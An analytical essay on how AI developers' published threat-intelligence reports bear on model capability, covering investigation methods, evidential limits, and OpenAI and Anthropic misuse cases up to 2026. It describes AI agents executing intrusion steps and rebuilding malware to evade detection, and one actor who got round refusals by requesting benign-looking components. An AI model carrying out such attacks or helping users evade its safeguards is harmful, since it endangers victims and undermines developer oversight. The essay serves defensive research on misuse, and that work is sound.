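# AI developers' threat-intelligence reports as evidence of what their models can do

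## What these reports are and how developers produce them

A threat-intelligence report is an account an AI developer publishes of misuse that it found, investigated and stopped on its own service. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has issued such reports since February 2024, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, since March 2025. Most consist of case reports, each about one operation or one threat actor. A threat actor is a person or group that uses a model for crime, espionage, covert influence or some other prohibited purpose. The actors range from romance scammers to suspected state espionage services.

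The companies publish mainly to help other defenders, but the cases may also be evidence of what the models can do. In pre-release evaluations, the developer and testers it invites try to measure a model's dangerous abilities on a limited set of tasks in a limited time. Criminals and spies can work with the released model for months, with their own tools and strong motives, so the record of their use might reveal abilities that the tests missed. Most importantly, it might show that malicious users got the models to do more work on their own than the tests had shown.

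OpenAI compared misuse with test results from the start. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) described five state-linked groups that had used its models mostly for research, translation and basic coding. The company judged this consistent with earlier tests by outside security experts, who had found that GPT-4 added only a little to what an attacker could do with public tools. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by contrast, the model executed or coordinated parts of the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. But the two reports are more than two years and several generations of models apart, so we can't conclude from the contrast alone whether any test missed anything.

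### Origins in security and platform reporting

Security firms have long published reports on hacking groups. These reports typically name the group, describe its methods and list technical traces that other defenders can use to recognise it. Social media companies adopted the practice for networks of fake accounts they had removed, and by 2022 Meta was issuing a quarterly report on adversarial threats. In May 2024 OpenAI exposed five covert influence operations, which are campaigns that try to sway opinion while hiding who runs them. It said in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that it was publishing its findings "as other tech companies do".

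The full report, OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), also used existing methods. It arranged each case by actor, behavior and content, a scheme associated with the research firm Graphika. It indexed technical traces by the phases of an online operation, following a framework from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that Meta also used. It assessed impact with the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far their material spreads. Category 2 means activity on several platforms without a breakout to real audiences, and the higher categories involve media pickup or effects on policy.

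A few months later, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) adapted the scheme to AI by replacing "content" with "completions", the outputs a model returns to a user. For hacking cases, it sorted users' requests into categories that Microsoft had proposed for MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI, had earlier done similar work as Graphika's first head of investigations and as Meta's global lead of threat intelligence, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025).

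The format these reports inherit limits what they can show about capability. It helps defenders learn who is attacking and how to recognise them. An evaluator would first ask how many attempts a model needed, how often it failed and how much people had to correct it, but the format has no standard place for those figures.

### Basic terms

A *capability* is something a model can do, such as planning a two-week family holiday by rail. A *latent capability* is something it can do under some conditions of use but that no test or user has yet revealed. The same model might, for example, be able to replan the whole trip within minutes of a train being cancelled, though nobody has had reason to try it. *Elicitation* means getting a model's best performance, for instance by giving it the timetables, allowing it more time and asking it to check its first draft.

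Elicitation often involves building a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and splits a job into steps. For the holiday, the scaffold could provide a web browser, a calendar and a list of bookings still to make. An *agent* is a model that works toward a goal through such software, choosing each action based on the result of the last. For example, an agent would buy the tickets that a chatbot would only recommend.

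*Autonomy* is the extent to which a model carries out and sequences steps without a human deciding each one. A model booking a trip has low autonomy if the traveller approves every purchase, and high autonomy if the traveller sets a budget and the model does the rest. *Uplift* is how much more a person achieves with the model than without it. A professional travel agent might save an hour, while someone who has never planned a trip abroad might get one they could not have arranged otherwise. High autonomy does not imply high uplift, since the model may make a booking on its own that the traveller could have made in ten minutes. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

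*Safeguards* are the developer's measures against harmful use: refusal training, classifiers (programs that flag suspect requests or outputs), monitoring and bans. If the traveller tries to pay with a stolen card, the model may decline, a classifier may flag the attempt, and the developer may close the account.

Security analysts divide a cyberattack into stages, which together they call a kill chain. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), gets into its network (initial access), then collects passwords and moves from one machine to the next. The attacker may also set up a way to return later (persistence) and remove data (exfiltration). Some attackers then demand money from the victim (extortion). A model contributes little to an attack by drafting one deceptive email for initial access, and much more by running several stages in succession. Case reports differ greatly in which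 of these they describe.

### How an investigation proceeds

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI's reports describe much the same course.

Detection can begin with the company's own tools and enforcement staff, with partners or with public sources. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators identified the 832 banned accounts that the company analysed in June 2026. Outside help has also mattered a good deal. OpenAI found one suspected Chinese hacking group after a source warned that the group was sending malicious emails to OpenAI employees. OpenAI says its investigators examined the infrastructure behind that campaign and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure. In another case, they started from web domains that Microsoft had exposed. Such leads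 make developers more likely to find actors whom somebody else is already watching.

Investigators then review what the accounts asked for and received, but a single exchange seldom shows whether the use was malicious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, that could be innocent or not depending on their context. The company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour over many interactions. It also searches for the outputs elsewhere, for instance by matching generated comments to posts on Telegram. OpenAI's staff have used ChatGPT to categorise, translate and summarise suspects' conversations. The company says this has cut some analytical steps from days to minutes, though human judgement is still necessary throughout.

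Attribution, or establishing who is behind the activity, relies on clues such as the language of the prompts, working hours, a registration email address or an overlap with published research. These clues often fall short of proof. OpenAI linked a cluster of Korean-language accounts to activity that the security firm Trellix had described and noted that the signs were consistent with North Korean hackers, but declined to attribute the activity itself. A suspect's own statements may not help either. One user mentioned in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI could offer no independent evidence of this in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025). Anthropic gives a tracked actor a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number, such as GTG-20006, so that it can follow the actor without identifying who it is.

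An error in attribution affects estimates of uplift more than conclusions about what the model did. The logs record the model's actions regardless of who was using it. But estimating uplift requires judging what the actor could have done alone, which would be very different for a novice and a state hacking team.

Once the company concludes that the activity breaks its rules, it bans the accounts, but the actor may come back. After OpenAI banned accounts behind a Philippine commenting campaign, it believed, based on technical and behavioural signs, that the same people had tried several times to return.

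The findings then go to the teams that maintain the safeguards. Anthropic uses them to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards. OpenAI also passes them into its Preparedness Framework process for assessing dangerous capabilities, so a misuse case can inform the same judgements as pre-release evaluations do.

Developers can learn facts they lack by sharing their findings with governments and other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) gives two examples. In code that suspected North Korean actors were debugging, OpenAI found unknown download addresses and submitted them to an online scanning service. Several security vendors then began to detect the files. In a romance-scam case, OpenAI sent its findings to other companies, and Meta's follow-up investigation pointed to a newly established scam compound in Cambodia. Developers are more selective about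 what they publish than about what they share in other ways. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has identified, and warns that they are not typical misuse.

### What the developer can and cannot see

A developer has detailed records of its own service, including prompts, outputs and account data. For an agent, the records also include tool calls (the instructions by which a model runs a program or fetches a page) and any results the scaffold returns to the model. According to OpenAI, AI companies see the middle of an operation, because threat actors most often turned to OpenAI's models after obtaining internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, and before releasing finished posts or malware. Email providers see the earlier part and social platforms see the later part. The middle position can help developers link activities,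 because people bring many different tasks to the same model. For example, one account holder wrote both social media comments against a Chinese dissident and anti-American articles for Latin American newspapers, which an outside observer might never have connected.

Developers usually cannot see what happens off their service. For example, a user in China had ChatGPT debug code for a tool that appeared to monitor social media for protests, but OpenAI could not tell whether, how or where anyone had deployed it. An operation's results are just as hard to check. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) relied mainly on what the scammers themselves typed to describe a Cambodian romance scam. Their inputs suggested that they had hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures. One company's logs may also miss some of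 the AI work in an operation, since threat actors may use several models at different points, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes.

Outside research has shown how far this can mislead. In October 2024 OpenAI rated a Russian operation called "Stop News" Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, largely because British websites seemed to have entered partnerships with it. The French agency VIGINUM and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to place material on the sites without their administrators' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to Category 2. The revision concerned the operation's reach and did not affect OpenAI's knowledge of what its model had written.

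Developers can see more of an operation when the actor uses AI as an agent. When a malware developer used ChatGPT to write pieces of code in 2025, OpenAI could see the code but could not independently verify whether anyone used it, because the model executed none of the actor's tools. In the Russian espionage case that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006, AI ran commands against victims' systems. A log of such commands and their results is direct evidence of what the AI did, whereas a chat log shows only advice or text that somebody may have used. Even with a command log, the developer may not learn what human operators did between sessions or what happened to the stolen data.

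### The two series through October 2026

OpenAI's reports of 2024 and 2025 mostly covered several cases each, and from October 2024 they mixed hacking with influence campaigns and, later, scams. The reports it has published since June 2026 are narrower. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a single campaign, and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. Anthropic's series moved toward cases in which the model did more of the work, beginning with *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* in August 2025.

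| Date | Developer | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2024 | OpenAI | Five state-linked hacking groups, found with Microsoft |
| 30 May 2024 | OpenAI | Five covert influence operations |
| 9 October 2024 | OpenAI | Hacking and influence cases, from more than 20 operations stopped that year |
| 21 February 2025 | OpenAI | Surveillance, job fraud, scams, influence and hacking |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Malicious uses of Claude, including an influence operation |
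| June 2025 | OpenAI | Ten cases of influence, hacking, job fraud and scams |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Data extortion, North Korean job fraud and ransomware sales, among others |
| 7 October 2025 | OpenAI | Malware development, phishing, scams, surveillance proposals and influence |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Autonomous attacks by a suspected state-sponsored campaign |
| 25 February 2026 | OpenAI | Scams, influence operations and the targeting of US persons |
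| 10 June 2026 | OpenAI | Two probably Chinese influence campaigns on US technology policy |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse |
| 25 August 2026 | OpenAI | A Russian campaign built around a supposed think tank |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Cases from seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse |
| 8 October 2026 | OpenAI | Russian and Iranian influence operations with false fronts |

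Recent evidence in these series about models that carry out attacks themselves comes almost entirely from Anthropic, because none of OpenAI's four entries from 2026 centres on a hacking operation. The cases also mostly involve models less capable than the strongest ones. Those in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic's more capable Fable and Mythos-class models appeared in only one, a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs.

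## What a misuse case can and cannot prove about capability

Suppose a developer reports that an intruder used its model to break into a company and copy the customer database. Readers could conclude that criminals want this kind of help, that the model can hack, that it can hack on its own, or that the pre-release evaluations missed something. Each conclusion requires different evidence, so a case report may establish one without establishing the others.

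### A ladder of claims

The table lists six claims that a case report might support, in order of how much evidence they need.

| Claim | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
| The actor asked for it | Prompts and account data |
| The model answered | The model's outputs, including any refusals |
| The output worked | Results from the target's systems, preferably with confirmation from the victim |
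| The model did it without step-by-step direction | A complete log of human messages and model actions in order, together with the scaffold |
| The actor could not have done it otherwise | Results of the same or similar actors without the model |
| Earlier tests had not shown it | Full pre-release results for the same version of the model, including the tasks it failed |

A developer can usually show from its own logs what the actor asked and what the model answered. But the request is evidence only of what the actor hoped the model could do, and the answer may be wrong. For example, a confident-sounding plan for breaking into a network is weak evidence of hacking ability until someone carries it out.

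Evidence that an output worked has to come from outside the conversation, because models' reports of success are sometimes wrong and criminals exaggerate. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, intruders at an energy company claimed that they could remotely control the current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. Only the energy company's records or a test on a charger could show whether this was true.

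Autonomy is harder to establish because it depends on who chose the sequence of steps. In the Russian espionage case GTG-20006, AI agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product flagged it, and the human operator stepped in mainly to revise the written instructions behind the workflows. The model ran many steps without approval for each one. But a person had written the instructions, so an analyst would have to read them alongside the log to tell how much of the planning the model did.

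Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all of the work in another case, a theft of login tokens from more than 40 organisations. To check this, a reader would need to know how many messages the operators sent, what they decided in each one and how often they corrected the agents' mistakes. A single correction at a critical moment could matter more than hundreds of routine commands. The same question about the operators' contribution arises for GTG-1002, the suspected state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025.

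Whether an actor needed the model and whether earlier tests had missed the capability are separate questions. An expert hacking team might use a model for something the team could already do, even though no test had recorded the model doing it. The reason no test had recorded it also matters. Evaluators may never have tried the task, which is a gap in coverage, or they may have tried it and seen the model fail, in which case their result may have been misleading.

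Anthropic's ARiES score for accounts that misuse its models combines the actor's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact, so a high score may reflect how dangerous the actor is more than how capable the model is.

### One success as a lower bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that when a model completes a task, this "conclusively establishes" that it has the capability. This sets a lower bound on what the model can do. They were writing about evaluations, but the argument applies equally to a verified misuse case. One real break-in proves by example that such a break-in is possible.

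A misuse case, though, sets a lower bound on what the model, the scaffold and the human can do together. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that published capability scores mix what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do. To separate the two, the study ran five models in three scaffolds on the same tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Nobody varies the parts of a criminal operation in this way, so a case report can't show how much each part contributed. This matters a lot when judging the model, though it may not matter to a victim, who faces the whole combination.

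The bound is also specific to the target. Barnett and Thiergart caution that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. An intrusion into a company with unpatched servers would be weak evidence of how the same model would perform against a well-defended bank.

One success also doesn't establish a success rate. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's reach, the share of tasks it can solve, from its reliability, how often it solves them. They ran each task five times and counted it as within reach only if the model solved it at least twice, to rule out lucky one-off successes. A case report may describe one success out of an unknown number of attempts. The same report could result whether an intruder got into one of three companies or one of 3,000. One in 3,000 would suggest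 a much less capable model, but even a low success rate can do harm at scale. At 1%, an attacker who tries 1,000 targets can expect about ten break-ins.

Collecting more reports does not reveal the total number of attempts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes and can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. Organisations seldom report when their controls worked. The registry also counts each event once, whether it had one victim or thousands.

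### Four explanations for a surprising case

If a verified case goes beyond what pre-release evaluations showed, the evaluators may have underestimated the model, but other explanations are possible.

The attacker may have been better at eliciting the model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

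Larger budgets can also help, though not on every test. McFadyen and colleagues gave models far more tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, than evaluators typically allow. This raised average scores by about 12 percentage points on both Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. It added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark whose budget was already large. On 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the test did not find their ceiling. The models were told when they had solved a puzzle, which made it easier to keep searching. Real intruders often get similar feedback, for example when they try a stolen password.

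This does not mean that attackers generally elicit more from models than evaluators do. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, though perhaps not states, and that access to models without safety training could give evaluators another advantage. But amateurs can also use tools that others have built. According to Anthropic, publicly available attack frameworks now reproduce much of the scaffolding that a suspected state-sponsored campaign used in 2025.

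Alternatively, the test may have measured something other than the abilities needed to cause harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes testing models on tasks that its researchers believe are closely correlated with the abilities needed to cause severe harm. Failure on these proxy tasks then counts as evidence that the model lacks those abilities. This reasoning fails if performance on the proxies doesn't match performance on the real tasks. A test can be easier than a real attack because real networks are more complex and have live defenders, as the 2026 essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out. It can also be harder, for instance if it requires a model to take over one particular network when a criminal could look for the weakest of thousands.

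A third possibility is that the developer already knew about the ability and its safeguards failed. The DeepMind approach separates the argument that a model is unable to cause harm from the argument that mitigations will prevent harm. If the developer was relying on mitigations, a successful misuse case counts against those mitigations but provides no new evidence about capability. Such failures are plausible. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied people with little biology experience and found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

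Finally, the human may have supplied what the model lacked. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that states, criminal organisations and experts already have some of what they need, such as expertise, money, infrastructure or access. An experienced intruder can recognise a bad suggestion, choose a promising target and take over when the model gets stuck. A test of the model alone may therefore have measured the model accurately without showing how much a skilled person could do with it.

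Evaluators could distinguish between these explanations by experiment if the developer kept enough of the record. They could rerun the original test with the attacker's scaffold and budget. If the model now passed, poor elicitation would explain the earlier result. If it still failed the test but succeeded in a copy of the attacked network, the test had probably measured something else. The original results might also show that evaluators had already seen the ability. Evaluators could estimate the role of operator skill by giving the same scaffold to less experienced operators and seeing how far they got.

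### Why silence is weak evidence

A model could have a dangerous latent capability that has not yet appeared in any threat-intelligence report. For it to appear, some actor must find the capability, and the developer must detect the actor and publish the case.

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how much the last two steps matter. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of detecting each capable actor and a 10% chance of publishing each case it detects. Each actor then has a 1% chance of appearing in a report. If the actors are independent, the chance that none of them appears is 0.99^50, or about 61%, for 50 actors, and 0.99^200, or about 13%, for 200. Someone who initially thought 50 such actors and none were equally likely would still put the chance of 50 at about 38% after seeing no published cases.

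It is generous to assume that each actor's chance of being caught is independent, because actors who use the same method may all escape the same detector. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the developer's tools miss everyone who uses the method, and a 10% chance that the tools work, in which case each actor still has the 10% chance of publication. The probability that the developer publishes no case is then about 90%, even with 200 actors.

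With other numbers, an absence of reports could be informative. If a developer had a 0.5 probability of detecting each actor and a 0.5 probability of publishing each case it detected, the chance of seeing no report on any of 50 independent actors would be less than one in a million. But no developer can directly measure its detection rate, because it would have to count the actors it missed. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* identifies two groups that are especially easy to miss: attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, and attackers who split the work among several providers. Reports from victims may not fill that gap, since the essay cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement.

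Drug-reaction reporting is a useful comparison because researchers can check voluntary reports against hospital records. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that put under-reporting as high as 94%. In Canada, only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme. AI developers search their own logs and may do better, but the Canadian figure shows that even severe cases can go unreported.

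Some cases are also more likely to be published than others. *A tale of two cybers* examined 629 public reports from commercial security firms between 2009 and 2018. It argued that firms look for novel methods, high-profile victims and high-profile attackers, partly because the reports help to sell their services. Only 82 reports, or 13%, discussed a threat to civil society. One security firm found that activists, journalists and similar targets made up 36% of the people targeted in a phishing campaign by the Russian group APT28, yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society.

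A dramatic case may advertise a powerful model, but it also exposes weak safeguards, so it is hard to say whether developers' commercial interests favor publicizing such cases overall. Anthropic acknowledges that it selects cases for novelty, which makes its reports useful for finding examples of what is possible but not for learning what is typical.

### What failed attempts show

Developers also describe actors who tried something and failed. Such failures might seem to set an upper limit on what a model can do, and there is a simple statistical method for estimating upper limits in other settings. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) uses the example of a surgeon who has not yet seen a certain complication. If it has occurred in none of *n* operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about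 3/*n*, provided that *n* is above 30.

This "rule of three" follows from a short calculation. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failures in a row, the upper limit would be 1%.

But the rule requires the tries to be independent and equally likely to succeed, which attempts at misuse rarely are. If the 300 failures come from ten actors who each repeat one mistaken approach 30 times, they provide roughly as much information as ten independent tries. The exact upper limit on the success rate after ten failures in ten tries is about 26%.

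Differences in users' skill cause a bigger problem. If one user in 100 is competent and succeeds half the time, while everyone else always fails, the average success rate is 0.5%. The chance that 300 randomly chosen users all fail on one try each is then about 22%. An investigator who saw only those failures could conclude that the model was useless for the task, even though competent users succeed half the time.

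Controlled studies confirm that many users get less from models than the models can provide. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices using them. In a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 40% of participants with AI access never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. Criminals might have stronger motives to learn, but a clumsy criminal's logs would still mostly show that person's limits.

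When a developer bans an account partway through an operation, the attempt looks like a failure but may only be unfinished. Failures are more informative when a skilled actor works on a task for weeks and the logs show the model making the same mistake each time. Even then, they are evidence only about that version of the model and that scaffold.

### The missing comparison in uplift claims

Anthropic tries to measure uplift, but its logs cover only what happened with AI. Investigators have to estimate what would have happened without it. Anthropic makes such an estimate when it writes that the September 2026 hacking campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

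The trial by Hong and colleagues shows why the comparison matters. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI for eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of biology tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. Taken alone, the four successes with AI would make an impressive set of case reports of novices using it to complete a demanding workflow.

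The trial had too few successes to show whether AI helped. The data were compatible with AI users' success rate being anywhere from about a quarter of the unaided rate to about 2.6 times that rate. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, again with wide uncertainty. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support.

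Even specialists found it hard to guess how people would do without AI. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the unaided group would complete the core sequence, but only 6.6% did. The researchers made the opposite mistake about one task, growing cells, in which many more unaided novices succeeded than they had expected. An investigator who judges what a hacker could have done without a model makes the same kind of guess, often knowing much less about the person.

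A model's uplift also depends on what people would use without it. In a trial, researchers have to keep the control group away from AI, which is difficult now that search engines include it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that participants may also use commercial AI tools after hours. A real criminal without access to one company's model may use another company's model or an open-weight one. In that case, AI as a whole could provide a great deal of uplift even if any single model added little.

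Case reports can sometimes offer a partial substitute for a control group. If a hacking group has a long public record, investigators can compare its speed and reach before and after it adopted AI. This keeps the actor the same, but the group may have hired people, bought tools or chosen easier targets in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about incident and threat-intelligence reports, which "rarely allow for confident attribution" because unrelated factors may explain the trends. A ban could provide another comparison. If an operation slowed sharply after losing access to the model, that would suggest the model had helped, unless the actor had gone into hiding.

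Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but their results date quickly. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 participants, half of them with AI tools, attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND found no statistically significant uplift. By June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI of April 2026 made offensive hacking much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. An investigator therefore could not use the RAND trial to argue that the model made no difference in a case from the summer of 2026.

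## OpenAI's case reports, 2024 to 2026: faster work, little new ability

OpenAI made its clearest comparison of misuse with test results in February 2024, when it published short descriptions of how five state-affiliated hacking groups had used its models. Most of the groups had sought material for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malicious software (malware).

| Group | Affiliation | Use of OpenAI's models |
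|---|---|---|
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools, debugging, scripts, probable phishing content |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translation of technical papers, public information on intelligence agencies and regional hacking groups, coding help, research on how programs can hide on a computer |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | App and web scripting, probable phishing content, research on how malware avoids detection |
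| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Lists of Asia-Pacific defence experts, explanations of publicly known software flaws, basic scripting, phishing drafts |
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Research on satellite communication and radar imaging, scripting |

OpenAI judged this consistent with earlier red-team tests it ran with outside security experts, which found that GPT-4 offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking.

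The agreement between these two findings adds little evidence, because the experts tested what GPT-4 could do for an attacker, while the groups mostly used it for research and routine coding. A request to translate a technical paper looks the same in the records whether the model is a poor hacker or an excellent one. Nearly all the evidence that models could do little for attackers in 2024 therefore came from the tests. The cases do show that five groups with skill, money and strong motives had not, on the accounts OpenAI caught, found an ability that the testers had missed. But OpenAI did not publish how long the groups had used the models or how many requests they had made, so it is hard to say how thoroughly they had looked.

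### Hacking cases through 2025

In October 2024 OpenAI reported that it had still seen no meaningful breakthrough in threat actors' ability to create new malware or build large audiences. In February 2025 it described accounts that might belong to North Korean hackers, some of whom behaved like the group Emerald Sleet. A year earlier that group had wanted help with basic scripting. The new accounts were used to debug tools that break into computers by guessing passwords, and to research open-source software for controlling machines remotely. The change could mean that the models had become more useful to the group, or only that OpenAI had caught different members.

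OpenAI concluded that its models either refused these users' requests or gave answers that offered no novel capability. Such answers are weak evidence about what the models can do, and refusals are no evidence, because the models might have been able to write what they refused to.

The June 2025 report gives more detail about one developer, a Russian speaker who hid malware in a copy of a popular tool that adds a crosshair to video gamers' screens. The malware was meant to steal passwords and login data stored in victims' browsers. The developer used ChatGPT to help write and repair it piece by piece. Each conversation dealt with one small improvement, and when the program crashed, the developer pasted in the code and the error report and asked what was wrong.

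The developer already knew Windows well, chose each feature and put the pieces together, so the model had very little autonomy. OpenAI, which named the case ScopeCreep, judged that the developer was trying to speed up the work and that the malware's abilities were "not particularly novel". The pasted error reports also showed investigators the developer's tools and live servers. OpenAI banned the accounts and worked with the code-hosting company to take the malware down. Some samples had already appeared on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, but OpenAI saw no widespread distribution. OpenAI stopped the project at what looked like an early stage, so nobody knows how far the developer would have got with several more months of help.

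OpenAI also banned accounts that used infrastructure related to two Chinese hacking groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. Their users mostly modified scripts, set up servers and looked for public information about US military networks and satellite equipment. But one user researched how to run a language model in a loop where it proposes a step in a break-in, reads the result and proposes the next step, which is the basic design of a hacking agent. OpenAI did not report that this user ever got one working. It found no evidence that its models had given these groups anything they could not have obtained from public sources.

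By October 2025 OpenAI had reported three more hacking cases. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Chinese-speaking operators who targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. They used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. A typical email was short and polite, and claimed to come from an invented academic or conference organiser. The operators often asked ChatGPT to change the tone or regional vocabulary. They also used it to write and debug code. Some of this code resembled malware that the security firms Volexity and Proofpoint had been tracking, which suggests that ChatGPT was helping with the group's main tools, not just side projects.

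The operators were competent but careless. They discussed the details of encrypting their malware's traffic and then protected it with a simple fixed key. They also left implausible contact details in the signatures of their phishing emails. These mistakes may reflect the operators' judgement more than the model's knowledge. OpenAI thought the model had helped the group improve its language, write routine code faster and fix failures more quickly.

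Another October case involved a Russian-speaking developer with apparent links to criminal groups. When the models refused direct requests for malicious code, the developer asked for components that also have legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. Many requests required deep knowledge of Windows, but others were as simple as generating passwords in bulk. The third case involved Korean-speaking users. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in the related attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions.

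### The evidence for "old playbooks"

When it released its October 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster, and that they did not gain new offensive capability from its models. By then it had reported on more than 40 networks. It based this conclusion on many cases in which people used AI for individual steps of an operation whose overall design had not changed.

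A scam group probably based in Cambodia invited people to WhatsApp chats in which half a dozen supposed investors discussed their trades. The group had invented the investors and translated their whole conversation from Chinese in one block. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to write fraudulent content, organise schedules, and assign desks and dormitory places. An influence network from China looked for niche forums and lists of common Tibetan names, and got results similar to a search engine's. OpenAI described the benefit as "greater convenience, but not necessarily a greater capability".

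OpenAI did not measure either half of its judgement that AI made the actors faster but gave them little new ability. It had no figures for how long the same work took before they adopted AI, so it inferred the gain in speed from the kind of help they requested. It counted an ability as new only if the model offered something beyond public resources and well-known techniques. That standard can miss uplift to a particular actor. A fluent English message is nothing new by OpenAI's standard, because a scammer who speaks no English could in principle hire a translator, but that scammer may never have been able to send one before.

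Fraudulent job applicants whose methods matched those of North Korean schemes are the hardest cases to describe as only faster work. In early 2025 they used OpenAI's models to invent applicants and referees and to answer technical questions during interviews. OpenAI also saw them use the models to write code and message colleagues in jobs they appeared to have won. A few months later, others were generating tailored résumés with automated scripts. AI mostly saved these people time if they were good programmers with poor English, but it gave them a new ability if they could not have done the work themselves. OpenAI could not assess how successful they were and had no record of how they would have performed without AI.

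### More automation and more models in 2026

OpenAI's February 2026 report includes a romance scam in which AI did one stage of the work by itself. Social media advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked them to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent them to the messaging service Telegram. There, some replies were automated and others came from human operators using ChatGPT. A supposed mentor later pressed each victim for larger and larger payments, in messages that ChatGPT wrote and translated. The chatbot's autonomy was limited to a narrow job at the start, and people remained involved in the later stages, when the scammers took most of the money.

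The same report contains evidence, rare in this series, of what an actor did without the model. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and memes online, none of which appeared to come from its models. The operators evidently did not need ChatGPT to launch the campaign. Its help might still have made the campaign better, since the posts OpenAI found attracted almost no attention.

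The user also claimed that police teams were running Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers. In another case, a pro-Russian writer targeting African readers used ChatGPT to prepare image requests for Google's Gemini and to edit a picture that Gemini had apparently made. One company's logs can miss AI work like this.

### Why reach does not measure the model

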